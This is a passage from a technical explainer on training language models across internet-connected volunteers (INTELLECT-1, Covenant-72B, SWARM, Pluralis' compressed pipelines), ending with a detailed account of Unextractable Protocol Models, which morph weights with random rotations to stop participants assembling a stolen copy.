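The finished model was roughly as good as one Meta had made almost two years earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. A model with 10 billion weights would be expected to score between the two, but INTELLECT-1's score was closer to the smaller model's. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it did worse than both.

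Those comparisons reflect differences in the training text as well as the effect of the network. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that came out around the same time and took a similar amount of computing to train. By that standard, training over the internet did not waste much computing.

The software firm Arcee AI led much of the work of turning the donors' raw model into a chat assistant. The training data for this step included outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had released for free.

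### Covenant-72B: open to anyone with eight B200s

Covenant-72B is much larger, with 72 billion weights, and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The start-up Covenant AI ran the project on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking permission. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, and on average 24 were active at a time. The system scored their updates and used up to 20 in each round, with an average of 16.9.

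Although participation was open to "anyone", most people were excluded because each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. This is a data-centre server that few individuals could afford, though Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, described it as commodity hardware. In an early progress report, *checkpoint one*, Templar Research said it was working to reduce the computing each participant needed.

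Participants trained for 20 minutes, completing 30 inner steps, and then used SparseLoCo to exchange updates. Lidin and colleagues say the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. That figure is for nodes limited to 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile. At the compression the team used, one update for a 72-billion-weight model is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Each participant also has to download the updates of up to 19 others, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The chips would then be busy for two-thirds of the time at best. The figures fit much better if the limits apply to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case the participants had connections of several gigabits per second. Either way, each extra update in a round adds 2 GB to every participant's download.

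Open entry also made the run harder to plan. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, on a schedule fixed in advance. Fewer people took part than the Covenant team had planned for, so the run needed more steps to reach its target amount of text. The team extended the schedule by holding the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps.

### How good the models are

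Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B, two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centres. The scores, given as percentages, differ from those in the INTELLECT-1 report because in these tests the models saw no worked examples before each question.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained over | internet | internet | internet | data centre | data centre |
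| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

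Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the computing. This efficiency should not be attributed to the network, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and Covenant's team could use better-filtered web text that came out later, followed by a final stage of training on instructions, code and mathematics. The team says the comparison is not fully controlled. The scores do show that a changing group of unvetted participants can train a model of this size without ruining it.

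The chat versions are less evenly matched. Covenant's follows instructions better than K2's, scoring 64.7% against 45.5% on the IFEval test, but it is well behind on primary-school maths problems (63.9% against 79.0%) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0% against 69.8%). The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) said people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but called it a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

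Consilience 40B differs from the other models in this section. Nous Research trained it on a network called Psyche, with participants it had approved in advance. The training method, DeMo, has the nodes exchange small, heavily compressed updates after every step instead of working alone for long stretches. Consilience used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, yet it scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and on MMLU it did no better than guessing.

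A bigger training run over the internet clearly doesn't guarantee a better model, but there are reasons to be cautious about this result. A rival team ran the tests, using a checkpoint from Consilience's first run while the project was still under way. The training text may also explain part of the gap. More than half of INTELLECT-1's text came from a collection selected for educational value, which should help with exam questions, while Consilience was trained mainly on general web pages and code.

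### Prime Intellect returns to the data centre

After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections better. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program scores the attempts, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights that the company improved this way.

Producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and nodes can do it separately. They don't need the latest weights, since attempts from a version two to five steps old are still useful. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and the ones producing attempts used four times as much computing as the ones updating the weights. Anyone could join. The network started from QwQ-32B, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had already published, rather than training a model from scratch.

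Prime Intellect, the company best known for decentralised training, used a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success could lead to larger decentralised runs because the training method was similar, though Prime Intellect's choice of a central cluster gives some reason for doubt. By June 2026 the company had also joined NVIDIA's Nemotron coalition.

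### Every participant can keep a copy

DiLoCo and DeMo are forms of data parallelism, so every participant has the full set of weights and can save a copy. This is true even if participants compress their updates or send only a few layers at a time. A Covenant participant splits the model across eight chips, but it owns or rents all eight, so it still has all the weights. A node that produces attempts for INTELLECT-2 also needs the weights, because it has to run the model.

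Copying INTELLECT-1 during training would have been particularly easy. A new node began by downloading the current model from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes, while the other nodes paused. It could then have left without doing any training. Someone with Covenant's weights from one round could have kept them up to date by downloading the chosen updates and averaging them. The excludability ratio for both is close to zero, since an attacker needs almost no computation to obtain a model that took weeks to train.

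This does no harm when the developers plan to publish the weights anyway. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 with its training data and intermediate checkpoints, and Covenant AI published its model under the permissive Apache licence. But the money then has to come from something other than selling access.

INTELLECT-1's computing came from donors. Running 112 chips for the full 42 days would take about 113,000 GPU-hours and cost $226,000 at $2 an hour. The actual cost was lower because the run started with fewer chips. Thirty sponsors can cover that between them. It is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars Long had in mind when he argued that volunteers could not keep up.

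Covenant's participants earned newly issued TAO tokens, so the value of their pay depended on the token's market price and did not require anyone to buy access to the model. On 9 April 2026, within weeks of the technical report, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a network that was supposed to have no one in charge. Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off the token payments that were the team's income and had sold large amounts of TAO to put pressure on the team.

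Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend those payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The token's price fell by 15% on the news before partly recovering. Users could keep using Covenant-72B whatever the outcome of the dispute, because its weights were already public. Covenant AI's researchers have kept working on the method and released a revised version of the SparseLoCo paper in July 2026.

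## Splitting one model across many computers: SWARM, Protocol Models and Node0

A Covenant participant needed eight B200 chips because every participant trained the whole model. Training even a model with 7.5 billion weights takes about 120 GB of memory, because each weight, its gradient and the usual optimiser's two running averages take 4 bytes each. Gaming cards have 16 to 32 GB. Long concluded that a network open to people without large clusters has to split the model, so that each contributor stores only part of it. Most decentralised projects have avoided splitting the model, and Epoch AI names Pluralis as a notable exception.

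### What crosses each boundary

For one sequence of 4,096 tokens in a model of width 4,096, with 16-bit numbers, the activations that one stage sends to the next come to:

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 34 MB

At 60 Mbps, the activations take 4.5 seconds to cross each boundary in the chain, and the gradients take another 4.5 seconds to come back. A node in the middle has to upload both, so it can handle one sequence every nine seconds, or about 460 tokens a second. A single chain of such nodes would need 69 years to process a trillion tokens.

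The chips would be idle for nearly all of that time. Snewin estimates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that an RTX 3090 gaming card needs 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to process a batch whose activations take about 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbps.

Unlike DiLoCo's nodes, a pipeline node can't work alone for long stretches, so the network must either train models that need more computing for every byte sent or compress the data it sends.

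### SWARM: several nodes for every stage

Researchers had already tried splitting models among volunteers. Learning@home, a 2020 design by Ryabinin and Gusev, distributed a model's experts, but it supported only certain architectures and needed connections of at least 1 gigabit per second. Petals, from 2022, let volunteers each host a few layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and chain their machines together to run or fine-tune it. BLOOM's weights were already public, so Petals didn't have to train the model from scratch or keep it secret.

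Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, designed a training method for machines that are slow, mismatched and likely to disappear. Each stage has several replicas on different nodes. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, guide small batches of text through the stages:

1. The trainer checks a shared directory to see which nodes currently hold the first stage.
2. It picks the node with the least accumulated processing time, so a node that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches.
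3. If that node doesn't respond, the trainer bans it for a while and gives the batch to another replica.
4. The trainer does the same at each later stage, and the gradients then travel back down.
5. Once the replicas of a stage have collected enough gradients, they average them and update their weights.

Every five minutes, a node moves from the least busy stage to the most overloaded one and downloads that stage's weights. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using a 32-hour record of cloud machines coming and going. Rebalancing kept the pipeline at 96% of the best possible speed, compared with 83% without it. By the last hour, the pipeline without rebalancing was down to 45%.

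SWARM also relies on what Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations but produces only n² numbers to send. For a language model reading a fixed amount of text, doubling the width doubles the traffic at each boundary and roughly quadruples the computation in each layer, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. On 500 Mbps links, GPUs were busy 18% of the time with a small model, 32% with a model of width 4,096, and 82% with layers as wide as GPT-3's (12,288). Adding 100 milliseconds of round-trip delay cut these figures to 3%, 15% and 60%.

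The main test trained a model with 1.01 billion weights on 400 cloud servers that the cloud company could take back at any moment, each with one low-power T4 chip. After about four weeks, the model's loss curve looked much like that of an ordinary data-parallel run on 128 far more powerful A100 chips.

The model was unusual, though, because its 48 layers were divided into three groups of 16, and each group shared one set of weights. It took as much computing as a 13-billion-weight model but had far fewer weights to synchronise. With this design, the T4s reached 92% of the speed they would have had on a perfect network. With ordinary layers, T4s reached 46% and A100s 32%. The A100s did worse because they finish their work sooner and spend more of their time waiting.

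### Sending 40 numbers instead of 4,096

SWARM sent activations as 8-bit numbers, which would halve the 34 MB in the example above, but home connections need a much bigger reduction. Cruder compression is risky in a pipeline because every later layer works with the damaged activations, and the errors can grow from layer to layer.

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Protocol Models*, describes a way to send about a hundredth as much. The method depends on how the transformer, the standard design for language models, processes each token. Each layer receives a list of numbers for the token and adds to these numbers twice, rather than replacing them. Each addition is the result of multiplying by what the paper calls a projection matrix. The list at any boundary is therefore the token's starting list plus all the additions so far.

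Ramasinghe and colleagues constrain the projection matrices so that every addition, in every layer, is a combination of the same few directions. Suppose the width is 2 and the only permitted direction is (0.6, 0.8). A token starts at (5, 1). If the layers add twice that direction in total, the list becomes (6.2, 2.6). The sender subtracts the start and sends only the number 2. The receiver multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 2, adds the start, and gets exactly (6.2, 2.6).

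In the paper's experiments the width is 4,096 and there are 40 permitted directions. Every node keeps a table of them, U, with 4,096 rows and 40 columns:

sent = (activations − start) × U

rebuilt = sent × Uᵀ + start

Each token now needs 40 numbers instead of 4,096, about 100 times fewer. The 34 MB in the earlier example shrinks to 0.33 MB, which takes 0.04 seconds to send at 60 Mbps.

The receiver also needs the start, which comes from a table with one row per possible token. Training normally keeps changing that table. Confining the whole table to the 40 directions made the model worse, so Ramasinghe and colleagues split it into two parts. One part never changes, and every node gets a copy before training begins. The other part is trainable but stays within the 40 directions, so nodes can send it with the additions. This reduces privacy, because every node must receive the text's tokens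 to look up their rows. When people use the finished model, their text would reach the hosts of every stage, not just the lowest.

The node compresses gradients in the same way, sending only their components along the permitted directions. In the small example, a gradient of (3, 1) becomes 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This discards only information that the lower layers don't need, since they can only move the activations along (0.6, 0.8) and 2.6 is the rate at which the loss changes in that direction.

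Ramasinghe and colleagues call the method lossless because compression introduces no error into the constrained model. But that model still differs from an unconstrained one, because its weights have less freedom to vary. In a later Pluralis run, the constrained model had 8.6 billion trainable weights, while its unconstrained equivalent would have had about 12 billion.

The authors expect this to do little harm because ordinary training pushes models the same way. In an unconstrained 2-billion-weight model, they found that the projection matrices relied on fewer and fewer directions as training went on. Every 500 steps, the network also measures how much of the gradient falls outside the permitted directions and turns them slightly to capture more of it.

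The usual optimiser, AdamW, also needs adjusting, because it scales the change to each weight separately, which would push the matrices out of the permitted space. The method uses a single scale per row for one of the two projection matrices in each layer. It projects the other matrix back into the permitted space after every step, which takes about 1% as long as a forward pass.

### How well the compression works

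The first comparison used a 2-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, with one layer on each, connected by simulated slow links. Each version trained for 12 hours. The perplexities are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | Link speed | Tokens per second | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80 Mbps | 36 | 601.84 |
| Compressed | 80 Mbps | 592 | 23.01 |
| Uncompressed | 100 Gbps | 603 | 23.08 |

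This is mainly a test of speed. Even the faster versions processed only about 26 million tokens in 12 hours, which is very little for a model of this size.

A second experiment, which is better evidence about quality, trained a model with 640 million weights on 12 billion tokens, close to the recommended amount for its size. The constraint did not visibly reduce quality, at least at this size. The compressed model had a perplexity of 12.53 on web text, compared with 12.61 for an uncompressed one, and also did slightly better on books.

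The largest experiment trained an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on 64 L4 chips in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. Each of the 32 stages held one layer. The team never put neighbouring stages in the same region, so data passing between stages always crossed a slow link of 60 to 350 Mbps. Training was about as fast as with the same setup in a single cloud region, where links ran at 16 to 27 Gbps. Without compression, the four-region setup was 13 times slower. The test ran on cloud servers that one team controlled, so it gives little evidence of how well the method copes with strangers who switch their machines off.

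### Gradients that arrive late

Compression doesn't remove all the waiting. In a synchronous pipeline, nodes can't update their weights until a batch has passed up through every stage and its gradients have come back. An asynchronous pipeline lets each node process new text while it waits and update whenever a gradient arrives. By then the gradient is stale, because the node has changed its weights since it processed the text that produced the gradient. The delay is longest at the bottom of the pipeline, where signals have the farthest to travel.

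Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis (2025) deal with late gradients using a form of Nesterov momentum, an established optimisation method that computes gradients at the weights' predicted future values. Suppose a weight is at 2.00, has been rising by 0.10 per step, and its gradients arrive three steps late. The method computes the gradient at about 2.30, where the weight will probably be when the gradient arrives. Pluralis says the method outperformed both earlier asynchronous methods and a synchronous baseline. A later method, AsyncMesh, also lets the replicas of a stage synchronise in the background. It matched synchronous training on models with up to a billion weights.

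### Node0 and Pluralis-8B

Pluralis has now tried this with the public. In September 2025, Node0 accepted contributors with as little as a 16 GB consumer GPU, according to a copy of the project's *node0* page. Pluralis-8B followed in May 2026 on a rebuilt system, which *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

| | Node0 | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | just over 3 weeks | 40 days |
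| Trainable weights | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 36.6 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Outside participants | 303 | 176, with 330 nodes |
| Tokens per second | at most about 20,000 (calculated) | 170,000 |
| Final training loss | 2.75 | 2.41 |

More than 1,700 GPUs took part in Node0 over its lifetime, and many of the contributors had less than 100 Mbps of bandwidth. The run exposed problems that the controlled experiments had not. The replicas of a stage each average one slice of the gradients and share the result, so when a replica disappears partway through, its slice goes unaveraged. Some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers. Pluralis let training continue and brought the replicas' weights closer together by averaging a small sample of them every five steps. It evicted nodes that failed two rounds in a row.

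SWARM gave new nodes work first so that trainers could quickly learn how fast those nodes were. In Node0, slow nodes kept joining and leaving, so this rule slowed down the whole network. Pluralis moved new nodes to the back of the queue instead.

Snewin reports that Node0's loss tracked that of a centralised run, but gives no benchmark scores. The model can't have been very good, since it was trained on only about five tokens per weight, compared with a hundred for INTELLECT-1.

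Pluralis-8B trained for much longer but was harder to join. Contributors needed 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of RAM, a 200 Mbps download speed and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The network had room for about 60 contributors at a time. People asked to join from 612 IP addresses, and the network admitted 208 of those addresses, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. Contributors' nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000, many left at once and the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

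The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data-centre run would have. Above the 200 Mbps minimum, extra bandwidth made no difference to how much work a node did, which suggests that the compression reduced traffic enough to stop bandwidth from being a bottleneck. Nodes with longer network delays did less work, although they also tended to have slower GPUs.

Avraham and colleagues compared the loss with that of a reference run on a reliable cluster. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison isolates the effect of dropouts and mismatched machines. The reference run had a slightly lower loss, but it covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Pluralis-8B also stopped early, well short of the 154,900 steps in its learning-rate schedule, so it could probably have reached a lower loss with more training.

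The *Agora* report gives no benchmark scores, because the goal was to show that the system works rather than to build a strong model. Neither the report nor Snewin's account of Node0 announces a release of the weights. Training Pluralis-8B took about half as much computation as training INTELLECT-1 and a fifteenth as much as training Covenant-72B.

In another test in September 2026, Pluralis trained a 13-billion-weight model on 62.4 billion tokens, according to its *What is Agora?*. Nodes in this version pass activations straight to the next stage instead of through a trainer. They find each other through a central directory on Pluralis's machines, as its *Training Architecture* explains.

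### Splitting the weights does not hide them

Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights. In the Pluralis-8B run, no contributor had them, but Pluralis did. The company ran every node in the first and last stages and four nodes in each of the five middle stages. It also saved the stages' weights every 500 steps, so it could assemble the whole model at any time. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

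Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. The first and last stages alone accounted for 30% of the network's total capacity. If the company's 20 nodes in the middle stages used the same type of GPU, its share was about 56%.

Outsiders could work only on the five middle stages, which held 20 of the model's 32 layers, so someone who collected all five would still have lacked 12 layers. That protection came from Pluralis keeping both ends of the model to itself, and a network without a trusted company in charge would not have it. Avraham and colleagues suggest that contributors could host the first stage in future, because compression has made it lighter.

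SWARM's rebalancing would help someone collect the stages one by one, because a node that changes stages downloads a second piece of the model. In Pluralis-8B, new nodes could download their stage's weights while waiting in the queue, before doing any work. More than half of the addresses that got in were admitted again later, and the network assigned each arriving node to a stage based on where it needed capacity.

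Unextractable Protocol Models describes a method that repeatedly applies random transforms to the weights, to prevent pieces collected at different times from working together. No public run appears to have used this method. Avraham and colleagues mention it as an extension of their approach, but their detailed configuration for Pluralis-8B includes no such transforms. Pluralis also omits the paper from the research it lists as the basis for Agora, on the same page that covers all three public runs.

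## Unextractable Protocol Models: how the pieces are kept from fitting together

In an ordinary pipeline, a stage copied on Monday still works with one copied on Thursday, so an attacker can collect the model piece by piece. The attack is easiest after training, when the weights no longer change. Long and colleagues presented a countermeasure, the Unextractable Protocol Model (UPM), at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. In a UPM, neighbouring stages repeatedly change their weights in ways that cancel out. The model still gives the same answers, but a stage works only with neighbours copied at about the same time.

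### One morphing step

If you multiply a list of numbers by a matrix T and then by its inverse, T⁻¹, you get the original list back. The method hides this pair of multiplications inside the weights on either side of a boundary. In the simplest case, the lower stage ends by multiplying its activations by a weight matrix V, and the upper stage begins by multiplying what it receives by another weight matrix U. Long and colleagues call V the exit matrix and U the entry matrix. A morphing step then has four parts:

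1. The lower stage generates a random invertible matrix T, works out its inverse and sends the pair to the upper stage.
2. The lower stage replaces V with VT.
3. The upper stage replaces U with T⁻¹U.
4. Both delete T and its inverse.

The combined calculation was VU, and it is now VTT⁻¹U, which is the same thing. Only the numbers passing between the stages have changed.

For example, suppose the activations reaching the exit matrix are (1, 2). V is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and U is [[3, 0], [0, 1]] (written row by row), which triples the first number, so the result is (3, 2). Now let T be [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which rotates any pair of numbers by 90 degrees. The new V is T itself, and the new U is [[0, −1], [3, 0]].

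| Exit matrix | Entry matrix | Numbers sent across the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| old V | old U | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| new V | new U | (−2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| old V | new U | (1, 2) | (6, −1) |
| new V | old U | (−2, 1) | (−6, 1) |

An attacker who copied the lower stage before the morphing step and the upper stage after it gets (6, −1), which is useless. In a model of width 4,096, T has nearly 17 million entries. The network repeats the step at every boundary, perhaps every 30 seconds, and applies each new transform on top of the earlier ones.

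### The missing transforms

To make copies taken at different times work together, the attacker needs the product of all the transforms applied to the boundary after the first copy was made and before the second. Long and colleagues call this product the bridge matrix.

Suppose the network morphs the same boundary a second time, with T₂ = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]. The attacker has the original V and joins the upper stage in time to receive T₂. If the attacker multiplies V by T₂ and combines the result with the newest U, they get (6, −1), the same wrong answer as before, because the first transform is still missing. Multiplying V by both transforms in order gives the correct answer, (3, 2).

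If only one morphing step had separated the two copies, T₂ would have been the entire bridge matrix, and the attack would have worked. The network therefore makes every new node wait two steps before taking part. Steps occur every 30 seconds, so the wait is one minute, which Long and colleagues say authentication checks would require anyway.

The attacker can't calculate the missing transform from the upper stage's weights alone. Those weights are the product of an unknown transform and an unknown original matrix, so for any guess at the transform there is an original matrix that fits. An attacker can also try to use the activations passing between the stages, which contain more information.

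Nobody can check that a node deletes its transforms. A dishonest node can keep every transform it receives, but it receives only those for its own boundaries while it is there. The method depends on most participants being honest, so that an attacker's nodes are not in enough places at once to fit the pieces together.

### Fitting the transforms into a transformer

Some operations in a neural network give a different result if their input is transformed first and their output is transformed back. One common operation replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves (1, 2) as it is, but turns the rotated version, (−2, 1), into (0, 1), which rotates back to (1, 0). The transform has to cancel out before the activations reach an operation like this.

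Long and colleagues therefore divide the model into pieces of the form Φ(XU)V, where X is the input, U and V are the entry and exit matrices, and Φ can be any operation. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, fits this pattern. It begins by multiplying its input by three weight matrices, which all absorb T⁻¹, and ends by multiplying by a fourth, which absorbs the next transform. The transforms don't affect the calculation in between. Recurrent and convolutional networks can be divided in a similar way.

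When a piece has no weight matrix at one end, the node adds an identity matrix there and morphs it. The other side of the boundary must have real weights. If both sides had only identity matrices, the morphed matrices would contain only the transforms, and an attacker could delete them.

#### Normalisation

Transformer layers usually normalise their input before the first weight matrix, which interferes with this scheme. RMSNorm, the normalisation used in Llama and Qwen models, divides a token's list of numbers by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. It then multiplies each number by a separate learned weight.

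The learned weights are easy to deal with because the node can merge them into the entry matrix before morphing begins. The division causes no trouble if T only rotates the list, because rotation doesn't change the root mean square. For example, rotating (1, 2) by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1), and both have a root mean square of 1.58. A transform that stretches the list would change this value, so Long and colleagues add a matrix, Q, and measure the size of XQ instead of X. Q absorbs T⁻¹ at every morphing step, which cancels the stretching.

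Q begins as a random rotation. If it began as the identity, it would later equal the inverse of all the transforms so far, and anyone with a copy of Q could undo them.

Long and colleagues offer this solution only for RMSNorm. LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the list, and even a rotation can change that average. For example, rotating (1, 2) by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1), which changes the average from 1.5 to −0.5.

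#### Skip connections

A transformer layer adds to its input, so the input also passes around the layer's matrices on a direct path called a skip connection. The input arrives multiplied by the transforms of the boundary below but must leave multiplied by those of the boundary above, so the node needs a matrix on the skip connection to convert one into the other. This matrix starts as the identity, and transforms from both sides are multiplied into it.

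The conversion matrix makes the stage harder to steal. Without skip connections, a stage's weights fall into two groups, one depending only on the boundary below and the other only on the boundary above. An attacker who copied the stage twice could take one group from each copy. The attacker would need to copy each pair of neighbouring stages at about the same time, but could copy different pairs at different times. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility.

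With a skip connection, at least one matrix depends on both boundaries, so the stage no longer separates into two groups, a condition called full incompatibility. "Unextractable Protocol Models" estimates that an attacker then needs copies of every stage from within three consecutive morphing steps. Transformers already have skip connections, so they get this protection automatically.

In each transformer layer, attention and the block of matrices that follows it each have one skip connection and one normalisation, which makes four additional matrices per layer. The node also generates a private transform for the point between the two halves of the layer.

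### Why the transforms are random rotations

A good transform must be impossible to guess, change the weights a lot and cause very little rounding error. Long and colleagues mainly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. They draw the matrices from the Haar distribution, which makes every orthogonal matrix equally likely, so an attacker has no reason to try some before others.

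To generate a random orthogonal matrix, the node fills a square matrix with random numbers from a bell curve, makes it orthogonal with a standard procedure called QR decomposition, and corrects some of the signs. Inverting it is even easier, because the inverse is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

Rounding is the main reason to avoid stretching. Computers store a limited number of digits, so each morphing step introduces a small error, which later steps can magnify. The amount of magnification depends on the transform's condition number, κ, which is its largest stretch factor divided by its smallest. For an orthogonal matrix, κ is exactly 1. After n steps, the relative error in a weight matrix is at most roughly:

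- n × d × u × κ_W, if κ = 1
- [κ(κⁿ − 1) ÷ (κ − 1)] × d × u × κ_W, if κ is greater than 1

Here d is the width of the matrix, u is the rounding error of the number format, and κ_W is the condition number of the weight matrix itself. The limit grows in proportion to the number of steps if the transforms are orthogonal, and exponentially otherwise. If κ is 1.01, the part of the formula that depends on n is about 2 million after 1,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal transforms. After 10,000 steps it has 46 digits.

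Long and colleagues also checked how much these rotations change a weight matrix. They multiplied random matrices by random rotations and measured the cosine similarity between the results and the originals, which is 1 for matrices pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was always close to 0. A rotation by a tiny angle would leave the weights almost unchanged, but such a rotation is extremely unlikely to come up by chance.

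Rotation leaves a matrix's stretch factors visible. In the example above, U stretches one direction by 3 and leaves another unchanged, and the new U, [[0, −1], [3, 0]], has the same two stretch factors. But an attacker can no longer tell how these directions line up with the stage below.

"Unextractable Protocol Models" also tests transforms that rotate and stretch slightly. These are meant to make the weights harder to repair by further training, because neural networks learn smooth patterns sooner than rapidly varying ones. Each direction gets a random stretch factor between e^−ε and e^ε, where ε controls the amount of stretching. An overall scale factor goes up and down from step to step to stop the weights from steadily growing or shrinking.

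### A precise copy for the finished model

Rounding errors matter less during training because later updates correct them. Once training ends, they build up uncorrected.

Long and colleagues solve this by keeping a second copy of each stage on disk, in a more precise number format. Each morphing step changes this precise copy, and the node then loads a rounded version onto the graphics chip, so rounding errors don't carry over into the next step. They would carry over if the node instead converted the chip's weights to the precise format for each multiplication and then back again, because that would round the weights every time.

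For a width of 1,000, a weight matrix with a condition number of 1,000, and 10,000 rotations, the formula above gives a limit on the relative error that depends on the precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 10⁻⁸ and the limit is 100, which is too large to guarantee accuracy. With a 64-bit copy, u is about 10⁻¹⁶ and the limit falls to about one in a million.

These are worst cases, and the tests went much better than the first figure suggests. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 morphing steps to two published models, Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B. In 32-bit arithmetic, the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text changed by less than 0.01, and their probabilities for the next token barely moved. In the 16-bit formats commonly used to run models, they stayed stable with the precise copy, but without it the errors eventually made them unusable.

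At one step every 30 seconds, 10,000 steps take only three and a half days. A model in use for a year would go through about a million steps. The formula still gives a limit of about one in ten thousand after that many, so the precise copy should be enough, though nobody has tested it for that long.

### Training with Muon instead of Adam

When a network morphs its weights during training, it also has to transform everything stored by the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most optimisers store a running average of past gradients, called the momentum. If T rotates the weights, the new gradients are rotated in the same way, so the node can rotate the momentum to match.

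Adam, the usual choice for language models, also keeps a running average of the squared gradients. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, so a node can't work out what the average should be after a rotation. Suppose a node has stored the squares (9, 16). The gradient could have been (3, 4) or (3, −4). After a 45-degree rotation, the squares should be (0.5, 24.5) in the first case and (24.5, 0.5) in the second, and the node can't tell from the stored squares which is right.

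Long and colleagues therefore use Muon, a newer optimiser that keeps only the momentum. Before each update, Muon replaces the momentum matrix with a nearby one whose stretch factors are all 1. The node gets the same result whether it rotates the momentum before or after this operation, so with orthogonal transforms the morphed model should learn exactly as the original would have, apart from rounding. The same is true of plain gradient descent, with or without momentum.

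Stretching spoils this equivalence because it scales weights and gradients in opposite directions. If T doubles a weight, it halves that weight's gradient. A node could correct for this by keeping the product of all past transforms, but anyone with that product could undo the morphing.

Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so morphing weights during training would require switching to a different optimiser. The switch may not conflict with the compression Pluralis uses between stages, which restricts each layer's additions to a few directions. Pluralis later found that models trained with Muon also come to rely on relatively few directions, and developed a variant called NuMuon to strengthen this tendency. The published summary of that work doesn't mention morphing.

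### Does morphing affect training?

Long and colleagues tested this on three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, which they updated with RMSNorm and other newer components. They used a training recipe from a public contest to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text with as little training text as possible. Each model trained on 1.9 billion tokens, with a morphing step every half a million tokens, or about 3,800 morphing steps. The table gives the final loss on text not used in training.

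| Transforms | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Rotation only | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Stretching by up to 1% (ε = 0.01) | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Stretching by up to 11% (ε = 0.1) | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| Stretching by up to 65% (ε = 0.5) | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

Rotation raised or lowered the loss by at most 0.01. Stretching by up to 1% was also harmless, which again shows that the exponential formula describes a worst case. Stronger stretching did serious damage. It raised the smallest model's loss from 3.28 to 3.66, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 27 to 39, and it harmed the largest model more. With the strongest stretching, training went tolerably for at least 100 morphing steps and then became unstable.

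These results support the theory, but the runs were very short for the larger models. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion weights, so it was trained on little more than one token per weight. The theory gives no reason to expect problems in a longer run, as long as rounding errors stay small.

### The cost of morphing

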